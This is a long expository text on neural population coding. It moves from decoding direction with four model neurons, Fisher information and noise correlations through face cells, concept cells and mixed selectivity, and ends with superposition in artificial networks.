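The simplest way to decode the four rates is the population vector, which is the sum of one arrow per neuron. Each arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction and is as long as its firing rate. The arrows for 0 and 180 degrees partly cancel, leaving 17.32 (18.66 − 1.34) towards 0 degrees. The other two leave 10 (15 − 5) towards 90 degrees. The sum points in the correct direction, 30 degrees.

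Noise shifts the estimate. If the neuron that prefers 90 degrees fires at 18 instead of 15, the vector points to 37 degrees. Three extra pulses from the neuron that prefers 0 degrees would shift it by only about 4 degrees, to 26, even though that neuron is the most active of the four.

Maximum-likelihood decoding uses more information about the neurons than the population vector does. For each possible direction, it uses their tuning curves and noise to calculate how probable the observed rates would be, then picks the direction that makes those rates most probable. The two methods would give the same answer if all four neurons had independent, normally distributed noise with equal variance.

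But a neuron's noise usually grows with its firing rate. If the variance equals the mean, as in a Poisson process, the maximum-likelihood estimate for the rates with the three extra pulses is about 32 degrees, much closer to the true direction. The two quietest neurons fired at exactly the rates expected for 30 degrees, and the method gives them more weight because they are less noisy. This method requires the full tuning curves and the noise distribution, whereas the population vector requires only the preferred directions.

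### A neuron is most informative where its tuning curve is steep

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of responses determines the stimulus. For independent, normally distributed noise whose variance σᵢ² does not depend on the stimulus, it is

I(s) = Σ fᵢ′(s)² / σᵢ²

where fᵢ′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. If a decoder is right on average, the variance of its estimates cannot be smaller than 1/I(s).

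Suppose the noise in each of the four neurons has a standard deviation of 3 pulses per second. At 30 degrees, the squared slopes, measured per radian, are 25, 75, 25 and 75, so the information is 200/9, or about 22. The best possible estimate then has a standard deviation of about 12 degrees. The most active neuron supplies only an eighth of the information because it is near the peak of its curve, where a small change in direction barely changes its rate. Neurons whose curves are steeper at 30 degrees supply more.

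This result applies to small differences between stimuli and low noise. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a typical neuron's response reduces uncertainty about each stimulus. With low noise, the neuron was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its peak. With four times as much noise, it was most informative about the peak, because noise easily hides small differences in rate but rarely produces a very high rate. The neuron then helps make coarse distinctions between stimuli near its peak and all others.

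A neuron's "preferred stimulus" is therefore an unreliable label for it, as *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (2015) warns. Someone who names a neuron after the stimulus that makes it fire most may miss the distinctions its activity is most useful for making.

Fisher information also doesn't reflect occasional large errors. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* compares single-peaked tuning curves with repeating ones, which have several peaks. Codes with more Fisher information tended to need more time before a decoder could avoid confusing very different stimuli. An animal that has to react quickly may do better with single-peaked curves, even though they are less precise when there is more time to decode.

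### When neurons share their noise

If noise is independent, averaging over more neurons removes more of it. Suppose instead that n neurons have identical tuning and that the noise of every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a noise correlation of 0.1, a hundred such neurons are only about as good as nine independent ones, and adding more can't make them better than ten. In *Neural population coding*, Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) contrast noise correlation with signal correlation, which measures how similar two neurons' average responses are across stimuli.

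When neurons have different tuning, shared noise can reduce information about the stimulus, leave it unchanged or increase it. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, describe a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus but shares noise with one that does. A decoder can use the unresponsive neuron to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other's response. If their noise has a correlation of 0.8, adding the unresponsive neuron nearly triples the information, a contribution that testing units one at a time would miss.

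The damaging kind of shared noise looks like a change in the stimulus. In the four-neuron example, turning the stimulus from 30 towards 35 degrees raises the rates of the neurons that prefer 90 and 180 degrees and lowers the other two. If noise causes the same combination of changes, no decoder can distinguish it from a real change. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) calls such noise "differential correlations". If I₀ is the information without this noise and ε is the variance of the noise, the actual information is I₀ / (1 + εI₀), which never exceeds 1/ε however many neurons there are.

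Noise of this kind can begin in the sense organ. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits that population's noise along with the signal. Adding neurons in the cortex therefore cannot restore information that the eye did not provide.

Researchers disagree about whether the limit matters within the cortex. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, found that each added neuron in mouse visual cortex contributed less information than the one before, and predicted that tens of thousands would carry 95% of the information about a moving pattern's direction. Moosavi and colleagues, using recordings of up to 21,469 neurons per mouse, concluded that the information keeps growing, roughly with the square root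 of the number of neurons. They also showed that a curve that levels off can fit the data even when the information would keep growing with more neurons. Both conclusions extrapolate beyond the neurons recorded, but both imply that the code is highly redundant.

### Two stimuli at once

So far there has been only one stimulus. The table shows how the four neurons respond to two stimuli at once if each neuron's rates for the two stimuli add.

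| Stimulus | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 90° | Neuron at 180° | Neuron at 270° | Population vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 18.7 | 15 | 1.3 | 5 | 30° |
| 150° | 1.3 | 15 | 18.7 | 5 | 150° |
| 30° and 150° together | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 90° |
| 90° at 1.5 times the strength, with 270° at half strength | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 90° |

The vector for the pair points to 90 degrees, where there is no stimulus. The total rate is twice that for a single stimulus of normal strength, which suggests that something else is present, but the last row shows that a different pair produces identical rates. A decoder could recover 30 and 150 degrees if it knew that there were exactly two stimuli of equal strength. Even then, it could not distinguish one pair of opposite directions from another, because stimuli at 0 and 180 degrees produce a rate of 20 in every neuron, as do stimuli at 90 and 270 degrees.

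Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe. It differs from superposition in artificial networks, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) defines as the linear combination of several features in a shared space. The catastrophe also occurs in colour vision, where a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the cones.

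Narrower tuning would let a population represent two directions at once, since directions far enough apart would produce two separate peaks of activity. Adding more neurons with the same cosine tuning would not help, because the two patterns would still add up to a pattern with a single peak. The ability to keep simultaneous stimuli separate is the main argument for more selective codes.

The brain may avoid part of the problem. According to Pieczkowski, York and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal information encoding for multiple, simultaneously presented stimuli*, experiments suggest that a neuron's response to a pair of stimuli often equals the larger of its two separate responses, rather than their sum. In the example, the four rates would be 18.7, 15, 18.7 and 5. The population vector would still point to 90 degrees, but no single stimulus produces that pattern, so a better decoder could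 detect the pair. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* also reports that some cells in monkeys fluctuated between signalling one object and signalling the other.

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested whether having to hold several items at once makes a network develop selective units. They trained networks with 200 middle-layer units to repeat made-up three-letter words, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine. The networks learned either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

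Only the networks trained on lists from the larger vocabulary developed units for single letters. In one of them, 23 of the 30 letters had a selective unit by a loose criterion and 14 by a stricter one. Switching off a unit that was active for its letter caused errors on about a quarter of the words with that letter and almost none on other words. The networks trained on single words had the same inputs and outputs, with one unit per letter, but developed no letter-selective units, so the input format alone cannot explain the result. Most of the 200 units did not become selective, even in the network that needed selective codes.

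### Capacity and its costs

Ten on-off units can represent 10 items with a local code, 120 with a code that uses three active units per item, and 1,024 with a code that allows any pattern. These totals assume that only one item is present.

Ten local units can also show any of the 1,024 combinations of their ten items. The code that allows any pattern uses all 1,024 patterns for single items, leaving none for combinations. With three units active per item, two items that share no unit activate six units, and ten different pairs of items would activate the same six. Sparser codes reduce this overlap. In the simulated memory network of *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory* (2013), sparser representations allowed more memories to stay active at the same time.

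High capacity also conflicts with robustness. If every pattern stands for an item, an error in one unit turns one item into another. If each item instead activates exactly three of ten units, losing one active unit leaves a pattern that is recognisably wrong but fits eight items. A population code therefore survives damage only when it uses many more units than it needs to distinguish the items.

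The four direction neurons are too few to make the population vector robust to the loss of one. If the neuron that prefers 0 degrees dies, the vector for a stimulus at 30 degrees points to 98 degrees. With 64 evenly spaced neurons of the same kind, losing any one would shift the vector by less than 2.5 degrees. Even with four neurons, a decoder adjusted for the missing one could still recover 30 degrees from the other three, so robustness depends on the readout as well as the number of neurons.

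Overlap between patterns helps a network generalise, as Hinton and colleagues argued, but it also causes interference, because training on a new item changes connections that store old ones. Rapid learning can erase earlier memories. Bowers and colleagues describe a common view that the hippocampus uses sparse codes to learn quickly, while the cortex uses overlapping codes to generalise.

Their own results complicate this view. The list-trained networks with letter units recalled new words very well, while those that had learned only 30 words in lists used distributed codes and did badly on new ones. But a code with one unit per letter is still distributed at the level of words, since a new word shares its letters with familiar ones. The networks with letter units could generalise because those units stood for parts that can be reused in new words.

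The last trade-off is how easily another neuron can read the code. Suppose one unit is active when a light is on and another when a tone is on. No weighted sum of their activity, compared with a fixed threshold, can detect when exactly one stimulus is on. If a third unit responds only when both are on, adding the first two and subtracting twice the third does detect it. Panzeri and colleagues call such responses nonlinear mixed selectivity, and argue that they let simple linear decoders extract more kinds of information. A unit that seems to have no clear label may therefore make the whole code easier to read. Johnston (2020) also found that populations with mixed selectivity produced far fewer decoding errors for the same number of pulses.

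### What an experimenter can decode and what the brain uses

All these calculations show what someone could work out from the firing rates, but they don't show that the brain does the same. A cricket fleeing a gust of wind needs commands for its legs, and it could compute these from the firing rates of its four wind-sensitive neurons without computing the wind's angle.

deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, imagine two neurons that respond identically to visual motion, one of which has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output to other cells. An experimenter could decode motion from either, but the animal can use only one of them. They also describe a neuron with detailed responses to sound that, during sleep, serves only to trigger a startle at loud noises. For the sleeping animal, its activity means only that there was a loud noise, whatever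 else an experimenter could extract from it.

Some accounts require a representation to have both content, the information that a signal carries, and function, the effect it has on thought or behaviour. One test of function is whether random fluctuations in a neuron's activity predict the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same. Shared noise weakens this test, because a neuron that doesn't influence the choice may fluctuate together with one that does. If two neurons have exactly the same noise, only an intervention, such as silencing or stimulating one of them, can separate their effects on the choice.

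Interventions can also mislead about what a neuron encodes. deCharms and Zador describe a hypothetical pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second, regardless of what the animal senses or does, and keeps a circuit synchronised. Silencing it would stop the circuit from working, even though its activity carries no information about the stimulus.

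## What single neurons and populations encode in sensory cortex

Experimenters who record from a cricket's wind-sensitive neurons know in advance that the neurons signal direction, but in the visual cortex of mammals they first have to find out what each neuron signals. Visual information enters the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. In monkeys, one pathway continues through an area called V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where many neurons respond to objects and faces.

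### Orientation tuning in V1

A typical V1 neuron responds only to a small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and fires fastest when an edge or stripe there has a certain orientation. Physiologists often model such a neuron with a Gabor function, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its borders. The model multiplies the brightness of each point in the image by the patch's value at that point and adds the products. Stripes that match the patch in orientation, width and position give a large sum, and stripes at right angles to it give a sum near zero. Even a neuron that fits this model perfectly has the same ambiguity as a cone, because a faint stripe at its preferred orientation can produce the same response as a bolder one at a slightly different orientation.

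The model also explains little of how V1 neurons respond to ordinary pictures. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, tried to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons to photographs. After correction for noise, a weighted sum of the pixels accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in an average neuron's responses. A bank of Gabor filters and their squares, which also covers neurons that respond to a stripe whether it is light or dark, did only slightly better. Describing such a neuron as preferring vertical edges may therefore be accurate but omit most of what changes its firing rate.

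### Ten thousand neurons at once

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) reports seven recordings from awake mice. Each recording measured the activity of about 10,000 V1 neurons while the mouse viewed about 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. Showing each image twice made it possible to separate responses to the image from noise, since only the former should recur.

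Principal component analysis can be used to estimate how many different things a population of neurons signals. It finds the direction in activity space along which the responses to different images vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If two neurons always respond identically, all the variance lies along one direction, whereas if their responses are unrelated and equally variable, it is split evenly between two. For 10,000 neurons, equal variance along every direction would mean that no neuron repeats what others signal, and variance along only one would mean that they all signal the same thing.

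Stringer and colleagues found that the variance along the nth direction was proportional to 1/n, so the second direction had half as much as the first and the tenth had a tenth as much. If this law held for 10,000 directions, the first ten would contain about 30% of the variance, but it would take about 900 to reach 75%. Natural images have a similar statistical pattern, but the law persisted when the researchers removed that pattern from the images.

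They explained this as a trade-off between efficiency and smoothness. A population carries the most information when its variance is spread evenly. But if the variance falls off more slowly than about 1/n, the code is no longer smooth, and two nearly identical images can produce very different patterns of activity. A code that follows the 1/n law would then be the most efficient one that still represents similar images similarly.

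Pospisil and Pillow dispute the 1/n law. The original method chose its directions using variance that included noise, so noise could tilt them away from the directions along which the responses to images really varied most. When they simulated populations with a known spectrum, the method underestimated how steeply the variance fell. With their own estimator, the variance fell roughly as 1/√n over the first ten directions and roughly as 1/n^1.2 after that. They calculated that 357 directions would contain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The first ten still contained about 30%, much the same as under the 1/n law, but the variance was more evenly divided among them.

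Neither part of the new spectrum has the exponent that the smoothness theory predicts, so the spectrum's shape remains unexplained. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a 1/n law in monkeys too, but the result relies on the disputed method and only 166 neurons.

Both analyses confirm that the code in mouse visual cortex is highly redundant, so the claim that no other unit carries a neuron's information is generally false in V1. Averaging across redundant neurons removes some of the noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio along the first ten directions of population activity was on average 7.7 times that of a single neuron. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that models of V1 predicted activity along these directions over 25% better than they predicted the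 activity of single neurons. A scientist who wants a reliable signal that can be modelled would do better to use a weighted sum of many neurons' activity than the activity of one neuron.

A neuron's axis may still be better than an arbitrary direction. The leading directions are the best available, and most random directions would do much worse. We can't tell from the spectrum whether the neurons' axes are special, because the list of variances stays the same if we rotate the axes. But the cells don't seem to be interchangeable. Most neurons had weights near zero on the leading directions, and a few had very large ones. In one recording, about 75% of the inhibitory neurons had positive weights on the second direction, while the other neurons were evenly split between positive and negative.

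### Face cells and their axes

Brain scans of macaques show several small regions of the inferotemporal cortex, called "face patches", that respond much more to faces than to other things. Experimenters can therefore study how cells within these patches encode faces. Some cells in the patch called AM respond to only a few people's faces, whichever way the head is turned, so they looked like good candidates for grandmother cells.

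Chang and Tsao (2017) tested this with artificial faces in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They marked 58 points, such as the corners of the eyes, on each of 200 photographs. From these they derived 25 numbers for a face's shape and 25 for its appearance, meaning its colouring and texture once its shape has been adjusted to the average. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at the centre. They drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 face cells, 99 in AM and 106 in the middle face patches.

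Each cell turned out to have a preferred axis, a direction in face space along which its firing rate rose steadily from one extreme to the other. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the code as an equation:

r = c·f + c₀

Here f is the list of the face's features, c is the list of the cell's weights, and c₀ is a constant. If faces have only two features, and a cell has weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 10, the faces (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4) all give a response of 14, although they may look quite different. These faces lie on a line at right angles to the cell's axis. Moving along the axis, from (2, 1) to (4, 2), raises the response from 15 to 20.

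A cell that stored a particular face would instead respond most strongly to that face, and less to faces that differed from it in any direction. Chang and Tsao tested both models on 100 faces they had not used for fitting. The axis model explained 57% of the variance in the responses of 32 cells, and the stored-face model explained 42%. The axis model reached about 80% of the best possible score, given how much the cells' responses varied between repeats of the same face.

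They also tested a prediction about individual cells while still recording from them. For each cell, they computed its axis and generated 144 new faces that varied along the axis and at right angles to it. In the 22 cells tested, the response changed strongly along the axis and hardly at all at right angles to it.

The same model explains the cells that seemed to respond only to particular individuals. Their response stays low along most of the axis and rises steeply near one end, so only the few faces near that end drive them strongly. Those faces need not look alike, because they can differ in any direction at right angles to the axis. An experimenter with a small set of photographs might find only one face that drives such a cell, and conclude that the cell responds only to that person.

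A face cell responds equally to many different people, so its firing rate alone cannot identify any of them, and it is therefore not a grandmother cell. But a linear decoder using all 205 cells picked the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

A face cell combines facial features in a consistent way. One fixed weighted sum predicts its response to new faces, and the weights differ systematically between patches. Cells in the middle patches depended mostly on shape and cells in AM mostly on appearance, which helps AM cells respond the same way when a face turns. The axes don't have obvious names, because the average cell was significantly tuned to about six of the 50 features, most of which involve several parts of the face at once.

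Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the study, object that the grandmother cell was a straw man, since others had already proposed population codes for faces. This is a fair point about novelty, but it doesn't affect the main comparison. The theory that fit the recordings less well was a serious theory of object recognition and also a population code, in which each cell prefers a stored face and responds less to faces further from it.

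*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* questions what the axes represent. The experimenters made composite photographs by swapping the eyes, mouth, head and body of different macaques. Most neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded to local features, such as the eyes, and showed little selectivity for combinations. An axis code could produce this result, because a cell that responds only to the eyes ignores every change to the mouth. But whether a cell seems to mix features depends on the features we use to describe it. In the 50-dimensional space, a cell that responds only to the eyes would seem to mix several features, since most of those features change the eyes together with other parts.

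The axis can also change within a single response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells at first used the same axis for faces and other objects, one that separates faces from everything else. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they switched to a different axis for faces, which varied more from cell to cell and was better suited to telling faces apart. The same firing rate could therefore indicate the presence of a face early in the response and describe the face later on. As in the gustatory cortex, averaging over the whole response would blend the two.

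### Matching face cells to learned factors

Chang and Tsao's model would predict the cells' responses exactly as well if we replaced its 50 features with 50 rotated ones, because each cell's weights could be rotated to match. The model's success therefore shows that the cells have axes, but it leaves open whether the cells stand for concepts, because those axes may not correspond to anything a person could name.

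Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, approached this with an artificial network called a β-VAE. The network compresses each picture into the activations of a small number of units and then reconstructs the picture from them. During training, a penalty weighted by the parameter β encourages the units to vary independently. Such a network tends to develop units for separate factors, such as age or hairstyle, without using labels for them.

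The researchers trained networks on 2,100 photographs of faces and compared their units with 159 cells in AM, recorded while monkeys viewed the same faces. They predicted each cell's responses from a weighted sum of the network's units and scored how concentrated the weight was on a single unit, with a score of 1 if all of it was on one unit. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, including the hand-built face space and networks trained to recognise faces. One cell matched a unit for gender, and another matched a unit for whether the face was smiling.

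They set a ceiling by scoring small groups of the recorded cells against the full set of 159. The β-VAE reached this ceiling, which was below 1 because several cells often had similar tuning. Here too, a cell could represent a factor without being the only one that did.

The scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the cells with random mixtures of them, which suggests that single cells are better axes for these factors than mixtures are. But the mixtures were averages with only positive weights. Such averages blur differences between cells, so they are easier for single cells to outperform than rotated axes would be.

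The one-to-one match also left much of the cells' activity unexplained. A single unit accounted for more than half of the variance explained by all 50 features of the hand-built face space in only about 10% of the cells. The factors were not always easy to name either. When 300 people chose among 17 labels for each of 11 units, an average of 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across units.

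Higgins and colleagues then tested how much information a few cells could convey. They matched 12 units to 12 cells, predicted each unit's activation from its cell alone, and used the network to reconstruct faces it had not seen in training. The reconstructions were recognisable. Two similar networks trained without the same pressure to separate factors needed 27 and 30 cells, and one of them still produced worse reconstructions. Single cells can therefore carry usable amounts of information about nameable features, although only stimulating or silencing the cells could show whether the monkey's brain uses the information this way.

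### Putting neurons into words

Faces have an unusually well-studied set of features. For most V4 neurons, nobody knows which features to vary, so in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used AI models to propose and test descriptions of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques.

They worked with a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on the neuron's recorded responses to predict how it would respond to any image. For each neuron, the method had these steps:

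1. The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers selected the 15 with the strongest responses and the 15 with the weakest.
2. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. From the captions alone, it then wrote a short description of what seemed to excite the neuron and, if the neuron was active enough at rest, of what seemed to suppress it.
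3. Gemini turned each description into 15 prompts, and an image generator made new pictures from them.
4. A search rotated, shifted and resized each picture slightly, except that it allowed any angle of rotation, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response.
5. The researchers compared the response to the best picture with the neuron's predicted responses to all the photographs.

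The descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned oriented edges, stripe spacing and contrast, as decades of research would suggest. Those of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond to round, glossy, eye-like forms. The table shows how many neurons responded extremely to the generated pictures, and how many did to random photographs after the same search.

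| Neurons | Response to reach | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 in V4 | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| 205 in V4 | above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0% |
| 166 in V4 | below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| 438 in V1 | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| 438 in V1 | above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| 343 in V1 | below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

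These results are impressive, but exceeding the 95th percentile is easier than it sounds, because the score counts the best of 15 pictures. The best of 15 randomly drawn photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation or resizing. The random photographs in the table did so for fewer than 9%, so they do not seem to have been scored as the best of 15. The results for the 99th percentile are more convincing, because the best of 15 random photographs would exceed it for only 14% of neurons.

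The responses in the table are also all predictions by the twins, as the researchers did not show the generated pictures to the monkeys. They kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4, so the method successfully described about half of the V4 neurons originally recorded. The photographs come from ImageNet, which image models commonly train on. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twins may all handle such pictures especially well, which could make the descriptions look more accurate than they are.

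Even a perfect score would not establish that a neuron responds to only one concept. It would show that pictures fitting the description excite the neuron, but other pictures might excite it too. The description is based on 15 photographs out of 1.2 million, and a neuron can respond quite strongly to thousands of others. A stricter test would be to search for pictures that excite the neuron but are unrelated to its description.

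The descriptions also lose information about how neurons differ. Lad and colleagues found that similarity in the V4 neurons' activity had a correlation of 0.52 with similarity in the visual features of their preferred images, and of 0.36 with similarity in the captions. Some neurons with similar activity had nearly identical descriptions, so a description often fits a group of neurons rather than one.

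The two-sided descriptions follow from earlier work on the same recordings. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that many V1 and V4 neurons are active even without a preferred stimulus. One visual feature raises such a neuron's activity, and a different feature lowers it. These neurons do not fit the usual picture of a feature detector, which is silent unless its feature appears. About four-fifths of the neurons that Lad and colleagues studied had responses graded enough to be analysed at both ends of their response range.

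The firing rate of such a neuron, like that of a face cell, indicates a position on a scale between two extremes. Naming the neuron after the feature that excites it describes only one end of that scale. A low rate is also informative, as it would be for a face cell whose axis runs from narrow faces to wide ones.

### Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Neurons that seem to stand for one person are found further from the senses, in the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming long-term memories. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described these cells in 2005. *Simple and complex cells revisited* recounts that they responded to strikingly different pictures of the same person, landmark or object, and sometimes to the written name as well. The best-known example is the Jennifer Aniston cell.

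Tuning to an axis in face space could explain why a cell prefers several photographs of one face, but not why it responds to a printed name, which has no position in that space. These cells seem to respond to knowledge about a person rather than to the person's appearance. They are therefore weak evidence about sensory cortex, but the strongest evidence that single neurons anywhere in the brain can respond to the same concept across very different inputs.

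Cells like the Aniston cell probably each respond to more than one concept. A cell can look selective in an experiment even if many other images would also activate it, as is estimated for the Aniston cell. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 people, places and things, and an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of them at random. A cell that responds to 100 of the 10,000 has a 63% chance of responding to at least one of the pictures and a 37% chance of responding to exactly one, in which case it will look like a cell for a single concept.

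A cell that responded to only one of the 10,000 would have a 1% chance of responding during the test. Such experiments therefore tend to find cells that respond to many concepts and miss cells that respond to only one, even if those are common. The recordings are good evidence for a sparse code, in which each cell responds to perhaps 1% of familiar things. They provide little evidence that any cell responds to only one thing, but they can't rule it out.

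### Mixed selectivity and exclusive-or

The prefrontal cortex, which is also outside sensory cortex, lies at the front of the brain and helps animals follow rules and keep things in mind. Many of its neurons respond to combinations of variables, such as which picture an animal has seen and what it must do with it. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task and argued that this mixed selectivity is useful. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that they found the population's activity had more dimensions when neurons mixed the variables nonlinearly than when each neuron responded to one variable or to a linear mixture.

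Detecting when exactly one of a light and a tone is on required a third unit. This task is an exclusive-or, and a rule for choosing an action can have the same structure. Suppose a monkey sees a circle or a square. Under rule 1 it must look right for the square and left for the circle, and under rule 2 it must do the opposite. The table gives the activity of four invented neurons.

| Situation | Shape neuron | Rule neuron | Linear mixture | Nonlinear mixture | Look right? |
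|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Square, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Circle, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Square, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |

A simple model of a downstream neuron multiplies its two inputs by weights a and b and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold t. If its only inputs are the shape and rule neurons, responding to the square under rule 1 requires a > t, and responding to the circle under rule 2 requires b > t, so a + b > 2t. It must not respond in the other two situations, which requires 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t. Adding these two inequalities gives a + b ≤ 2t, which contradicts the first result, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

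The linear mixture doesn't help because it is the sum of the shape and rule neurons, so any weighted sum that includes it could be rewritten without it. The nonlinear mixture helps because doubling its activity, subtracting the shape neuron's and adding the rule neuron's gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, the correct answers in the four situations.

The shape and rule neurons place the four situations at the corners of a square, with the two "yes" situations at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the "no" situations. The nonlinear neuron adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into two groups, including the two that put everything in one group. A downstream neuron can perform 14 of them using only the shape and rule neurons, and all 16 if it also uses the nonlinear neuron.

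The nonlinear neuron is more selective than the others, since it responds in only one situation out of four, while the shape and rule neurons each respond in two. Someone interested in shapes would say that it mixes shape with rule, but someone who had a name for "square under rule 1" would say that it stands for exactly one thing. Real neurons rarely differ this clearly. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a range in which each cell weights the variables differently, so cells do not fall into separate types.

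Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports a limited amount in both areas, with more in the prefrontal one. Mixing can also prevent a downstream neuron from generalizing to a new rule. If the downstream neuron learned to detect squares from the nonlinear neuron under rule 1, it would miss every square under rule 2, whereas it could still detect them if it had learned from the shape neuron.

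The prefrontal cortex seems to use both kinds of code. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to a number, only to its place in the order, or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. Early in the task, the population represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. By the time of the decision, its activity varied along a few dimensions that were the same whatever the numbers had been, and a decoder using these dimensions also worked on pairs of numbers it had not been trained on.

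## Why trained networks share units among concepts

A neuron that responds to "square under rule 1" looks odd only to someone who has no name for that combination, but many units in artificial networks are harder to explain. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

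A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, but units can also be polysemantic in networks with enough dimensions for all their features. The cause matters to an engineer who uses a unit as an alarm for text about explosives, because it affects whether any weighted sum of units could eliminate the false alarms.

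### How superposition works

In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has a direction wᵢ in the layer's activation space and a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The layer's activations are the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Some evidence suggests that real networks add features in this way. *From superposition to sparse codes* reports that adding an image network's activations for an elephant to its activations for a pink ball gave a result close to its activations for a picture of both. This supports the claim that features add, but not the claim that there are more features than dimensions.

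A later stage can read a feature's value by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with the coordinates of the feature's direction as weights. If all the directions are at right angles, each reading depends on only one feature. However, n dimensions have room for only n such directions. Any further direction must overlap with others, so a feature that is present also changes the readings of some that are absent, an effect called interference.

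In a wide layer, the overlaps can be small. Overlap is measured from 0, for directions at right angles, to 1, for identical or opposite directions. Any five directions in two dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.61. For 2,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the corresponding bound is about 0.02. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once, so superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent.

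Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

One rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, reads the first feature from h, and another reads the second from −h. If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The smallest possible case of the superposition catastrophe occurs when both are active, because h is then 0, as it is when neither is active, and both readings are wrong.

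If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on 0.25%. The shared code gets both features wrong on those inputs, which makes 0.5 errors per 100 inputs. If the network used the number for the first feature alone and always read the second as absent, it would make 5 errors per 100 inputs. Sharing makes fewer errors whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

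The rectifiers are essential because a linear readout, which can only scale h and add a constant, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The two features are independent and vary equally, so each contributes half of the variance of h. At a 5% rate, a readout with rectifiers leaves only about 5% unexplained. An experimenter who tried only linear decoders could conclude that the layer barely represents either feature.

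Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each active feature then contributes −0.5 to the readings of the other two, and the rectifiers remove these negative values. With five evenly spaced directions, each active feature also adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. The network can remove this positive interference by subtracting a constant before the rectifier, but this also weakens the correct reading.

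### When a feature gets its own unit

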